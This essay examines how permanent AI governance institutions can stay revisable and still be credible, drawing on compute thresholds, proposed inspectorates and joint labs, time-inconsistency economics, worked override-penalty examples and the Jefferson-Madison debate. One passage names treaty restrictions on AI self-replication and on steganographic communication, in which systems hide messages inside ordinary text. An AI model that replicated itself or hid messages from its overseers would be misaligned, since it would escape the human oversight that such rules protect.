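# Permanent institutions for governing AI: how they can be revised and still be believed

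## What a permanent institution for AI would be, and why people want one

A permanent institution for governing artificial intelligence (AI) is a body or set of rules with no end date and its own procedures, and usually its own staff and budget. Researchers, diplomats and the heads of AI companies have proposed dozens, most of them international. The proposals differ greatly in what the body would do, but their designers all face the difficulty that governments and companies must be able to rely on the rules for years, even though nobody can forecast the technology that far ahead.

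The compute threshold illustrates the difficulty. It is a set number of training calculations above which special rules apply to an AI model. Training is the stage in which a model learns from data, and engineers count its calculations in floating-point operations (FLOP). Regulators like this measure because a developer knows the approximate figure before training starts, whereas the model's abilities become clear only afterwards. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, for instance, required developers to report models above certain thresholds (Wallsten 2026, *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*).

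Suppose that a treaty sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. A company that plans its data centres several years ahead wants that number to stay fixed. So does a government that has held its own developers below the threshold and trusts that a rival government is doing the same. But algorithms improve. If we assume, for simplicity, that these improvements halve the computation needed for a given level of ability each year, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP when the treaty began needs 5 × 10^25 after one year and 1.25 × 10^25 after three, an eighth of the limit. Developers can then build the kind of model the rule was meant to catch while staying well below the threshold. Someone therefore needs the power to lower it. Everyone who relied on the old number knows that whoever can lower it can probably raise it too, perhaps under pressure from a company that is about to cross it.

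Thresholds of this kind are meant to cover frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Many proposals are about later systems, either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as people can, or superintelligence, which is AI far better than the best people at nearly everything. The models that count as frontier change as more capable ones appear, and experts disagree about where AGI begins, so a treaty that used these terms would need somebody to decide from year to year which systems it covers.

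### What "permanent" can mean

A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. An organization is a body with members, a budget and usually a secretariat (a permanent staff), and most international organizations were created by treaty. "Institution" is the loosest of these words. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), uses it interchangeably with "organization" and applies both to formal bodies such as the World Health Organization, small offices that serve one treaty, and informal clubs of states such as the G7.

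"Permanent" can also mean that the founding text sets no end date, that the body lasts a long time, or that its rules are hard to change. These often don't go together. The US AI Safety Institute had no end date, yet the government dismantled and repurposed it in less than two years, as Wallsten points out. The International Telecommunication Union began in 1865 as a union for telegraphs. It has outlived the telegraph because its members kept giving it new work, and its mandate now extends to internet regulation, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The UN Charter, by contrast, is so hard to amend that it still contains clauses about the "enemy states" of the Second World War, which the General Assembly recognised as obsolete in 1995. Those clauses do little harm, but an obsolete compute threshold would do more,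 since governments might go on believing that it protected them.

Two further terms describe what people want from permanence. Credibility is the degree to which others expect a party to keep a commitment when doing so goes against its interests. Revisability is the degree to which members can change the rules by a recognised procedure, without breaking or leaving the institution. The two often conflict, so a designer has to choose how much of each to aim for, and for which rules. They don't always conflict, though: a rule that members revise on a known timetable may be quite believable between revisions, and a rule that nobody can amend may still lack credibility if everyone expects the strongest member to ignore it or leave. Maas and Villalobos list revision among the questions that the literature had left open in 2023, asking which rules should govern changes to an AI institution's mission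 and mandate as the technology develops, and whether members should vote by consensus or by simple majority.

### The bodies that people have proposed

New international bodies are one way to govern AI. Governments can also regulate at home and rely on the effects abroad, apply existing international law, or expand the mandates of existing organizations. Maas and Villalobos warn that states have lately tended to prefer extending existing institutions to creating new ones. They count 49 proposals for new bodies and sort them into seven models: building scientific consensus, building political consensus, coordinating regulation, enforcing standards or restrictions, responding to emergencies, doing joint research, and distributing benefits. Four kinds of standing body come up repeatedly.

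A scientific panel would tell governments what is known, but its findings would not bind anyone. Maas and Villalobos review a proposal by Kemp and colleagues for an Intergovernmental Panel on AI, modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. It would measure and forecast progress, with a full assessment every three years and quick reports on special issues in between. The United Nations has since set up its own scientific panel on AI. Roberts objects that the climate panel followed almost two decades of international scientific assessments, and that the science of AI risk is less settled than climate science was.

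A standard-setter would write common rules and leave governments to apply them. In 2023, Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization modeled on the bodies for civil aviation and shipping. It would certify countries rather than companies, and a country would pass if its regulation of AI developers met the international standard.

The best-known proposal for an inspectorate came from three founders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who called for an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts" in spring 2023. Inspectors from the IAEA, the International Atomic Energy Agency, check that states do not divert nuclear material into weapons. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, soon backed the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, is more detailed.

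A joint laboratory would move the riskiest research out of competing companies and into a shared facility. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, would restrict some AI development to an international joint lab. It would also ban anyone from developing AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safety measures exist. Besides the lab, the design could include a council for political decisions, a scientific commission, an agency to set standards and monitor them, and a mechanism to settle disputes. Under the proposal, a core group of countries could start, but the rules should eventually apply to all.

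These bodies differ greatly in how much credibility and revisability they need. A panel can revise its conclusions with each report, and its members give up almost nothing by joining. An inspectorate asks states to open sites they regard as strategic, and states will agree only if they expect their rivals to stay in the system even when membership puts those rivals at a disadvantage. The joint lab may be the hardest case, because a country that hands over its research cannot easily take it back.

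The Carnegie Endowment doubts that any one body will do all this. It expects a "regime complex", a collection of overlapping institutions with different members and no hierarchy among them, and thinks this would help governments adapt one piece without reopening the rest. The drawbacks are gaps, duplication and "forum shopping", in which a state that dislikes one body's rules turns to another body. A regime complex may be starting to form. Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* reports that China and 28 other countries founded a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026.

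Wallsten's own proposal is much smaller and would have no power over anyone. He wants an independent research institute with about fourteen resident scholars and roughly $12 million a year. Over a decade or more, they would work out the concepts that AI governance lacks, much as the RAND Corporation did for nuclear strategy. The institute's permanence would come from an endowment that donors cannot take back and a location far from any political capital. Wallsten reasons that specific rules will go out of date and that the ability to evaluate and adapt is the only investment that lasts. If he is right, it is the staff who revise the threshold, rather than the threshold itself, that should be made permanent.

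### The case for building them now

In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, an essay in *TIME*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue from precedent that humanity has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Both have run international bodies of this kind. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, was UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. Ahmet Üzümcü was director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which sends inspectors to verify that states destroy their chemical weapons and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2013.

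Their other public statements give more detail about what that would involve. Both signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on a set of outright prohibitions with "robust enforcement mechanisms". It offers examples without endorsing any of them, including a ban on handing nuclear launch decisions to AI systems. Such a ban would stay clear however good the algorithms become. Another example, a ban on deploying systems that are demonstrably more persuasive than human experts, would require constant measurement, and so a standing body to carry it out.

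Robinson has also argued against relying on voluntary arrangements. After the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, she said in a statement from The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, that AI safety "cannot be left to voluntary agreements between corporations and a small number of nations", and she called for binding, globally agreed rules. The group now wants governments to work towards a global norm-setting body, according to The Elders' *Artificial Intelligence*. Volker Türk, who holds Robinson's old post at the UN, also called company self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" in an open letter of September 2026, days after a former Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning, as reported in Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026).

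Üzümcü argues for acting early because the damage could be "serious and potentially irreversible". This is a stronger argument than the precedents provide. Rival states have run nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates together for decades, but those inspectors look for physical materials and plants. Wallsten notes that once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the spread is permanent. An institution set up after that would have much less to inspect.

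### The case for waiting

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, written in early 2025, the AI policy analyst Leicht argues that most of this work is wasted. He calls it "a priori" governance, meaning institutions and treaties designed before powerful AI arrives and before states have agreed on anything. His objection is political, and he grants that many of the designs are good.

His first argument concerns incentives. Most frontier models come from the United States, which can regulate them through its own institutions whenever it wishes and so has little need of other countries. In his view, a Chinese-led effort without equally strong American backing would very likely fail, because countries that want American chips and models will not risk joining it. Middle powers lack the leverage and expertise to push the United States and China. Verification adds to the difficulty.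 To prove compliance, the leading states would have to give outsiders some access to confidential weights and training processes, or at least disclose how much computing power a model took. Earlier agreements on civil technology rarely required such sensitive disclosures, so in this respect governing AI is closer to disarmament.

Leicht adds that governments disagree about how much AI matters. When the United States announced a "diffusion framework" that sorted countries into three tiers of access to advanced chips, he expected furious lobbying over the placements but saw very little. Governments' views will also keep changing during negotiations. The EU's AI Act began as a technical law on a marginal subject. Once AI gained prominence, ministers and heads of government took over from the technical advisers, the advisers' compromises mattered little, and the act almost failed. Leicht argues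 that a treaty would go through several such upheavals before anyone signed it.

He would rather prepare for "a posteriori" governance, meaning narrow deals that governments strike in response to a crisis or a cost they can no longer bear. His model is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which became possible only when Britain could no longer afford the naval race and America had little need to continue it. He thinks the useful work now is to keep short, modular proposals "in the drawer" for a late-night emergency summit, and to make sure that officials in countries such as Switzerland, India and Qatar understand AI before they are called on. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) similarly concludes that rapid progress may become feasible only in a crisis.

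Events since then have not settled the matter. Thomas Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, points out in GCSP's *Can Wisdom Triumph Over Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) that in the past two years states with fundamentally different world views have agreed on a convention against cybercrime and a treaty on ocean conservation. He thinks a shared sense of threat may be enough for rivals to cooperate. This is a fair reply to anyone who says that treaties are now impossible, but a weaker one to Leicht's point about verification, because neither treaty requires a state to show its rivals its most valuable technology. In NUS's *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, two people who were involved in the UN's advisory body on AI object to waiting. They write that the risks are no longer speculative and that AI is too important to leave to a handful of companies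 or a small number of powerful states. Leicht would answer that most agreements are worth little without the United States, the most powerful of those states.

Much of the disagreement depends on what the first real crisis will be like. If it is frightening but survivable, waiting for it does little harm and may be the only way to get countries to sign. If it does the irreversible damage that Üzümcü fears, a proposal kept ready for that moment will be no use. Leicht's argument about timing also matters for design more than he acknowledges. The risk that an agreement will be outdated before negotiations end is a reason to let its members update it, though no amendment procedure will give the United States a motive to join.

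Waiting would not avoid the problem of the threshold either. Exhausted leaders writing rules overnight will make more mistakes than experts drafting them over years, and Leicht himself cites the Treaty of Versailles as a warning. His preferred example of a narrow, reactive deal is the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. China and Russia supported it and Iran mostly complied, but the United States withdrew in 2018.

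## Why a promise that can be changed is hard to believe

Changes of leadership explain many broken promises. The United States, for example, left the Iran agreement under a different president from the one who had agreed to it. But the same leaders, with the same aims and no new information, can also have good reason to break a promise they made sincerely. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the best policy to announce today is no longer the best one to carry out once others have relied on it. A power to revise the rules can make the problem worse, because it gives those leaders a lawful way to abandon the policy.

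### How the problem arises

The idea comes from Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). The background paper for their economics prize (Nobel Prize, 2004) describes their subject as the "sequential choice of policies", in which a government decides again in each period.

One of their examples is a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody built houses. If people do build there, however, the best response is to protect them with dams and levees. Announcing that it will never build any is the right policy, because people would stay away if they believed it. But they have no reason to believe it, since they can work out what the government will do once the houses are standing. So they build, and the army's engineers follow with the levees.

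A training limit could fail in the same way. Suppose a company knows that its government could get the treaty's cap raised, so it builds a data centre that pays for itself only with training runs above the cap. Once the centre stands half idle and its lenders and workers are asking for help, the government has a stronger motive to get the cap raised. Rival governments can foresee this, so they have less reason to hold back their own developers in the meantime.

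Kydland and Prescott give the general argument for two periods. Let π₁ and π₂ be the government's policies, x₁ and x₂ the public's decisions, and S the welfare of society. The functions X₁ and X₂ describe how the public decides, and X₁ depends on π₂ because people look ahead. A government that plans both periods at the start chooses π₂ so that

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + (∂X₁/∂π₂) [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)] = 0

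The first two terms measure the policy's effects in the second period, and the last term measures the effect of expecting that policy in the first. By the second period x₁ is fixed, so the last term drops out and the government solves a different equation. The two equations give the same answer only if expectations had no effect on what people did in the first period, or if that effect made no difference to welfare. In the flood plain example, the missing term is the deterrent to builders.

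Their main application is inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. Suppose that each point of surprise inflation lowers unemployment by half a point. If everyone expects stable prices, the government can lower unemployment by one point by creating 2% inflation, and it may well want to. But people know this, so they expect inflation and build it into wages and prices. Expectations rise until any further surprise would do the government more harm than good. The country ends up with high inflation and the same unemployment as it would have had with stable prices. In a recent model from *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, by Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues, welfare is much lower than under a firm inflation target.

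This problem arises even when officials are capable and well-meaning. Kydland and Prescott write that the reason to deny policymakers discretion is not that they are "stupid or evil". An AI agency with excellent staff would have the same problem if it could reset the training limit each year to whatever then seemed best.

Frequent adjustment can also do harm. Kydland and Prescott simulated a government that sets a tax credit for investment, watches how firms respond, and resets the credit assuming they will keep behaving the same way. Firms then change their behaviour, so the government adjusts again. The process usually settled down, but always on a policy that some simple rule could beat. In one case the result was clearly worse than never adjusting the credit, and in another the swings grew with every round. Developers who expect a lower threshold next year might similarly rush to do their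 largest training runs this year.

Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them. Rules could still change, but they suggest that new ones take effect only after a two-year delay, when most of the people the government might want to surprise would have had time to adjust. This delay would suit a proposal to raise a training limit, but it would be a serious drawback for a proposal to lower one, because algorithms would go on improving while the members waited.

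### Constitutions, reputation and delegation

The most direct remedy is to put the rule beyond the government's reach, for example in a constitution. Kydland and Prescott point out that a majority might rationally vote to limit its own power to seize the wealth of the rich, because people who feel safe save more, which raises wages. In his 1986 conference paper *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, the economist Kenneth Rogoff explains why this is hard to do well. Nobody can list every future shock. A vague exception for emergencies invites abuse, and a long list of precise exceptions makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the government is complying. Rogoff adds that a government which cannot use one harmful tax may turn to another. By the same logic, a limit on training alone would encourage developers to use more computation on a model after its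 training ends.

Reputation can hold a government to its promise without any special law, because the government would lose the public's trust later if it broke the promise for a short-term gain. This is attractive for agreements between states, where there is often no court to enforce them. But reputation is fragile, in Rogoff's account, because many different patterns of belief can sustain themselves, including one in which nobody ever trusts the government, so it has no trust to lose. People must also be able to tell when somebody has cheated, which is another argument for simple rules.

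Credibility comes in degrees, and a small chance of reversal in each period becomes a large one over the life of a permanent institution. Schaumburg and Tambalotti (2003), in *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy*, measure credibility by the probability that a policymaker goes back on its plan in a given period. If that probability is 5% a year, the plan has about a 36% chance of surviving for twenty years.

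The third remedy is delegation. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that society can gain by appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does. The public expects this banker to resist the temptation to inflate, so expected inflation falls. But when a large shock hits the economy, the banker does too little to protect employment. Rogoff therefore finds that the ideal banker puts a large but finite extra weight on inflation. An AI agency might likewise appoint a director who is more cautious than its members. Developers would expect fewer favours from that director, but the director would also be slow to relax a limit that new evidence had shown to be pointless.

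Bennett McCallum raised a more basic problem with delegation in 1995. If a government cannot bind itself, it cannot bind itself to leave the central bank alone either. As long as it can take the power back, it still faces the temptation to create surprise inflation. Rogoff's answer is that taking the power back requires hearings, debates and votes, and that somebody usually benefits from the delay. Surprise inflation hurts creditors and helps debtors, so legislators rarely all agree on it. Even a commitment that lasts only a short time helps if the temptation passes quickly.

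### What central banks show

Many countries have tried delegation, so there is some evidence on whether it works. *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared sixteen members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and found that inflation tended to be higher and more variable where politicians controlled the central bank. The inflation figures, plotted for a textbook in Macmillan's *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence*, are averages for 1955 to 1988. The paper found little sign that political control affected growth, unemployment or real interest rates, so on these figures independence lowers inflation with almost no harm to the economy.

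The correlation between central bank independence and low inflation is weaker evidence than it looks. The Congressional Research Service's survey *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* warns that independence may be only the "proximate reason" for low inflation. Researchers also had to turn legal texts into numerical scores, and some samples mixed periods of fixed and floating exchange rates, in which central banks perform quite differently.

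In *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995), Adam Posen proposed that central bank independence depends on the support of an organised interest group, the financial sector. Banks and other financial firms dislike inflation, and where they are united and politically effective, they secure an independent central bank and defend it when its policies hurt. Posen notes that if the whole public wanted stable prices as badly as these firms do, independence would be unnecessary.

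Posen built a measure of the financial sector's opposition to inflation from features of each country. He argues that this opposition is stronger where the same firms offer every kind of banking, where the central bank does not also supervise banks, where the legislature has few parties, and where the state is federal. He applied the measure to 17 OECD countries from 1950 to 1989, and then added 15 developing countries. He concludes that both central bank independence and inflation followed differences in this opposition.

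He also has evidence that bears directly on credibility. If people believed an independent central bank, they would expect lower inflation as soon as it announced a plan to reduce it, and few workers would lose their jobs. But several studies, including one of his own, found that bringing inflation down reduced employment at least as much in countries with independent central banks as in other countries, and apparently more. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that independence works by making announcements believable. Inflation may instead be low because the bank is willing to keep causing pain and has a powerful group's support.

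Posen thinks the institution is still useful, because financial firms cannot bargain with a government over the price level themselves and need a central bank to act for them. In his view, neither the law nor political support is enough alone. An AI inspectorate would also need defenders, but the group with comparable expertise and access to officials is the AI industry, whose members would be subject to the inspectorate's limits.

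### A rule that can be overridden at a price

In 1992, Susanne Lohmann modeled a government that delegates monetary policy to a conservative central banker but can dismiss the banker if it accepts a penalty. After ordinary shocks, the penalty outweighs the benefit of dismissal, so the banker is safe and the promise of low inflation holds. After an extreme shock, dismissal becomes a real threat, and the banker gives in to the government to avoid it.

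A small example shows why this can beat both a rigid rule and no rule. Several countries agree on a training limit. In 10% of years, new evidence shows the limit is wrong, and a member that keeps to it loses 50. In the other 90%, the limit is right, and a member that breaks it gains 5 while the others lose 20. Only the member knows which kind of year it is.

If nobody may ever break the limit, the average loss is 0.1 × 50 = 5 a year, all from years in which the limit is wrong. If every member may do as it likes, members break the limit when it is wrong, which avoids that loss, but they also break it in all the other years. The average loss is then 0.9 × (20 − 5) = 13.5 a year.

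If a member can override the limit but faces a penalty of 10, it will keep the limit in an ordinary year, when overriding would gain it only 5. When the limit is wrong, it will override and accept the penalty to avoid losing 50. The average loss is 0.1 × 10 = 1. Any penalty between 5 and 50 would lead the member to override only when the limit is wrong. A penalty just above 5 would keep the average loss lowest, but 10 leaves some room for underestimating the temptation. The penalty could be political embarrassment or extra inspections. If it were a payment to the other members, the group as a whole would lose nothing.

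Banks similarly charge savers who withdraw their money early, and many savers pay the penalty. Ambrus and Egorov report that a major reason is a sudden need for cash. They show that the best possible contract can include such penalties, even though the money is wasted from the saver's point of view.

A race between developers breaks the mechanism. Suppose the race raises the gain from breaking the limit to 60 and, because much of that gain comes at the expense of rivals, raises the harm to others from 20 to 75. (If the harm stayed at 20, the members as a group would be better off allowing the breach.) The price of an override must now be above 60 to stop the temptation, but a member facing a loss of 50 from a mistaken limit would never pay that much to escape it. No price can therefore deter the harmful breach and still allow the justified one. At a price of 55, for example, a member would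 pay to break a sound limit and gain 60, but would not pay to escape a mistaken limit and avoid a loss of 50.

Reputation has the same problem. Suppose the others' compliance is worth 3 a year to the member, cheating would end that benefit permanently, and the member values each future year at nine-tenths of the one before. By cheating, the member would lose future benefits worth 27 today, which is enough to deter it from cheating for a gain of 5 but not for a gain of 60.

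The remaining option is to have someone else certify that the evidence has changed. The certifier need not be perfect. Suppose it is wrong one time in ten, in either direction, and that the member loses 10 by applying. In an ordinary year, an application has a one-in-ten chance of gaining 60, which is worth 6, so the member doesn't apply. When the limit is wrong, an application has a nine-in-ten chance of avoiding a loss of 50, which is worth 45, so the member applies. The average loss is 0.1 × (10 + 0.1 × 50) = 1.5. If the certifier were wrong more than one time in six, unfounded applications would become worthwhile, and the members would have to increase the loss from applying.

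| Arrangement | Average yearly loss when breaking the limit gains 5 | Average yearly loss when it gains 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid limit | 5 | 5 |
| Free discretion | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| Override at a cost of 10 | 1 | 23.5 |
| Certified change, application costs 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In a race, a limit that is easy to override does worse than no rule, because the member breaks it every year and incurs a penalty each time. Of the arrangements without a certifier, a rigid limit works best. Designers who are unsure whether a race is coming therefore have a reason to prefer certification, even though it does slightly worse in calm conditions.

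### How much freedom to leave

The example has only two kinds of year. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) solves a more general version, in which a person wants to save for later but knows that temptation will come. Needs that nobody else can observe will justify some spending. The person therefore chooses in advance which options to leave open.

Let θ be a person's need to spend now. Beforehand, the person values spending c and saving k at θU(c) + W(k). When it is time to choose, the person values them at θU(c) + βW(k), where β is less than 1 and a lower β means a stronger temptation to spend. A tempted person with need θ therefore behaves just like an untempted person with need θ/β.

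If an ordinary need is 1 and β is 0.8, a tempted person in an ordinary year behaves as if the need were 1.25. An urgent need of 2 is still well above that, so a suitable set of options can separate the two cases. If β is 0.4, the same person behaves as if the need were 2.5, which is more than the urgent need would justify. Amador and colleagues prove that once β falls to the ratio of the two needs, here one half, the best plan gives both cases the same amount and abandons flexibility. The race has the same effect on the training limit because it makes the temptation look stronger than a real emergency.

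When possible needs vary over a range, the best plan always includes a minimum level of savings, because some people will want to spend more than even the greatest genuine need could justify, and refusing them does no harm. The stronger the temptation, the higher the minimum should be. Under a condition that many common probability distributions meet, the minimum is the plan's only requirement, and the person may choose freely above it. The equivalent for AI is a cap on training with freedom below it, set lower when the pressure to race is greater. Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, had asked the same question about a central bank that knows more about the economy than the public does.

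Amador and colleagues also note that the conflict would vanish if an outsider could observe and verify the need, because the contract could then state what to do in each case. Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, studied the intermediate case, in which an outsider can verify the need at a cost. If that cost is low enough, the best rule is a threshold with an escape clause. The agent may do anything up to the threshold but must request an audit to go beyond it, and the audit establishes what the circumstances justify. Auditing every request is never best, however little it costs. When audits cost more, the best rule can be to audit only middling requests, but this works only if the rule-maker can commit to decisions that will look wasteful afterwards. Without that power, the threshold with an escape clause is again the best way to use audits.

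Governments already use such rules for their budgets. Since 2010, Germany's limit on borrowing has had an exception for natural disasters and unusual emergencies outside the government's control. Parliament must approve its use, along with a plan to pay down the extra debt. Trade agreements also contain escape clauses.

### Where AI departs from the models

The worked example assumes that everyone knows the odds and the stakes. In practice, no one can say whether new evidence will overturn a training limit in 10% of years or 60%, and some shocks will be of a kind nobody has thought of. If the limit were wrong in most years, the members would need a new limit more than an override. The example also assumes that each year's shock is independent of the last, but a limit that better algorithms have made obsolete this year will still be obsolete next year. In earlier work on government budgets,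 Halac and Yared extended the theory to persistent shocks. For AI, persistent shocks are a reason to have two procedures, one for granting a temporary exception and another for rewriting the rule.

The harm from a breach may also persist. In the example, the others lose 20 and the harm is over by the next year. If a developer trains a dangerous model and publishes its weights, the harm to the others lasts as long as the model remains useful. A certifier that approves one unfounded request cannot correct the mistake the following year. It should therefore be more willing to refuse requests than to approve them, and members will sometimes have to live with limits that have become pointless.

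In the models, the temptation also runs in a clear direction: governments want more inflation, savers want to spend, and members want a looser limit. For AI, the justified change will often be a tighter limit, to keep up with better algorithms. A procedure that makes every change slow and difficult would then keep an outdated limit in place. Members could reasonably make it easier to lower a training limit than to raise it, though a developer might then fear that rivals would propose cuts to hurt it.

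Kydland and Prescott get their result even though they assume that everyone agrees on what is good for society. States that sign an AI treaty will not agree on that. They will also have no legislature above them, as a central bank does, so a powerful member may ignore the certifier's refusal and go ahead. A certifier solves the information problem, but the members still need a way to enforce its decision.

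One way to make a promise believable is to take the power to change it away from people. *Extra-Constitutional Commitment Mechanisms* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), an essay by the legal scholar Oren Perez, contrasts laws with speed bumps, since a new mayor can change a speed limit more easily than dig up the road. Perez suggests that self-executing software could bind future governments as speed bumps do, and names AI safety among the problems that need such long-term commitments. A limit on AI training built into chips would be one such device. It would be highly credible because nobody could quietly suspend it, but it would also risk lock-in, where an arrangement can in practice no longer be changed even if nearly everyone wants to change it. Perez therefore argues that designers should include a release mechanism from the start, and that code needs one most because courts and parliaments have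 little control over it once it is running.

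## The case for keeping the rules open to change

The founders of an AI institution could make its rules credible by making them impossible to amend, but there are three main arguments against doing so: the founders know too little, they have no right to decide for people who come later, and AI may make it possible to keep a mistake in force indefinitely. People often conflate these arguments, but they lead to different conclusions about who should revise the rules and how often.

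### What the founders don't know

The argument from ignorance has three premises. An institution's founders know little about the systems their rules will cover. Their successors will know more. And the founders can't write a separate rule for every possible discovery, because they can't list the discoveries in advance. If all three premises are true, the successors should have the power to change the rules.

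The vocabulary alone makes the first premise plausible. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, mentions several things a treaty might restrict, including self-replication by AI systems and "steganographic communication", in which systems hide messages inside ordinary-looking text. These terms have no settled definition in public use, let alone in international law. The article also accepts that nobody can draft a contract covering every contingency. It does offer a partial remedy. AI systems can consult much longer texts than diplomats normally write, so drafters could add conditional rules that apply only if a specified technology appears. This helps with developments that somebody has already imagined. (For the rest, the philosopher William MacAskill recommends making the first arrangements interim ones.)

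The second premise is weaker than it looks. Successors will know more, but time inconsistency may also give them a stronger motive to loosen a sound limit. The case for letting them revise the rules depends on whether they would fix bad rules more often than they would damage good ones.

Suppose a sound rule has a 10% chance each year of becoming wrong, and then stays wrong unless members review it. A review repairs a wrong rule in 80% of cases and spoils a sound one in 30%. After one year, the rule has a 10% chance of being wrong without a review and a 29% chance with one, so the review does harm. After ten years, the chance is 65% without a review and 23% with one. A review starts to help after about three years. On these figures, ignorance supports revising rules occasionally but is a poor reason to revise them continually.

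When technology changes faster, rules should be reviewed sooner. If 30% of rules went wrong each year, a review would be worthwhile after the first year. Better reviewers can also meet more often: a group that spoiled only 5% of sound rules could usefully meet every year, even if rules went wrong at the slower rate. The example treats all mistakes as equally bad, but members should demand more evidence before changing a limit if wrongly loosening it could do permanent damage.

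### The claims of later generations

Even if the founders knew everything, their successors could object that they were never consulted. Thomas Jefferson made this objection on behalf of all future generations in a September 1789 letter, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*.

He starts from a principle he considers self-evident, that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living. Usufruct is the right to use property and take its produce without using it up. The dead have no rights over land, so a man cannot, by natural right, oblige whoever farms his fields next to pay his debts. If his heirs do pay, it is because their society's law requires it. A whole generation has no more rights than its members have between them, and two generations are like two independent nations, with no higher society to make such a law for them. So one generation can't bind the next to a debt or a constitution.

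Jefferson got his time limit from mortality tables. He imagined a society with 23,994 births a year, which by those tables would have 348,417 people over the age of 21. Half of them would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. After that, the majority who could have consented to a law no longer exists, and enforcing it is "an act of force, and not of right". (Researchers who later measured the lifespans of national constitutions got a similar figure.)

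Jefferson argues that laws should expire automatically because a later generation's power to repeal them isn't enough. It would be enough only if a majority could always get its way fairly. In practice the people can't all assemble, their representation is unequal, and factions and bribery corrupt their councils, so a bad law can survive for years after most people have turned against it. If the law expires automatically, its supporters have to get it passed again.

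Madison replied in February 1790, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, that the obstacles that stop people from repealing a bad law would also stop them from renewing a good one before it expired. Most property rights depend on such laws and would lapse with them, and those who wanted the old rights back would fight those who wanted new ones. Property would lose value as each expiry date approached. He added that frequent revision would create factions and deprive the government of the respect that comes with age.

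Madison also disputed the principle itself. He argued that the living inherit the improvements the dead made to the land, and owe something in return. A debt that paid for repelling an invasion, for example, may benefit descendants as much as the people who borrowed the money. Madison thought consent could be tacit, because otherwise no one who came of age would be bound by a majority's decisions until they had expressly agreed to majority rule.

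An AI treaty probably could not safely expire in the way Jefferson first wanted, because developers would plan for the date the limits ended, much as Madison expected property owners to do. Madison's invasion example also fits a treaty that prevents irreversible harm, since such a treaty would mainly benefit later generations. Tacit consent is less convincing among states of unequal power, since a small country may stay silent only because objecting would achieve nothing.

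Jefferson later made a milder proposal that withstands these objections. He wrote in a letter that the constitution should provide "a solemn opportunity" to revise it every 19 or 20 years. The old rules can then stay in force while people argue about new ones. For AI, the interval would need to be shorter, because Jefferson based his 19 years on how fast a population turns over, and AI changes much faster.

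The democratic argument and the argument from ignorance also differ on who should revise the rules. A panel of engineers that reset a compute threshold every year would satisfy the argument from ignorance. But from Jefferson's point of view, such a panel might be worse than a fixed number approved by parliaments, because the people living under the limit would have no say in it.

### Binding oneself and binding others

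Defenders of entrenched rules often appeal to the story of Ulysses, which the political theorist Jon Elster made the standard example of precommitment. *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (Kis, 2009) sets out the argument. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens but knows their song will make him swim to his death, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them not to release him, however much he begs. The ropes let him carry out the plan he made while he could think clearly. A people that expects moments of panic could bind itself in the same way with a constitution, and governments that expect an AI race could do so with a treaty.

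Kis reports several objections by the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron to comparing a constitution with Ulysses' orders to his crew. Panics are short, so a compulsory delay would deal with them and leave the majority free afterwards. Ulysses is also one man, whereas citizens disagree in good faith for decades. When a later majority wants to change a rule, there is no reason to assume the founders were the sober ones. Finally, Ulysses gave his crew exact instructions, but judges who enforce a constitution have to interpret abstract principles, so they exercise power of their own.

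Elster came to doubt the comparison between making a constitution and Ulysses having himself tied to the mast. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he points out that Ulysses also put wax in his rowers' ears, and so constrained others as well as himself. He quotes the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that political actors "never try to bind themselves, only to bind others". Elster finds this too stark, but closer to the truth than the idea that constitution-making is essentially self-binding.

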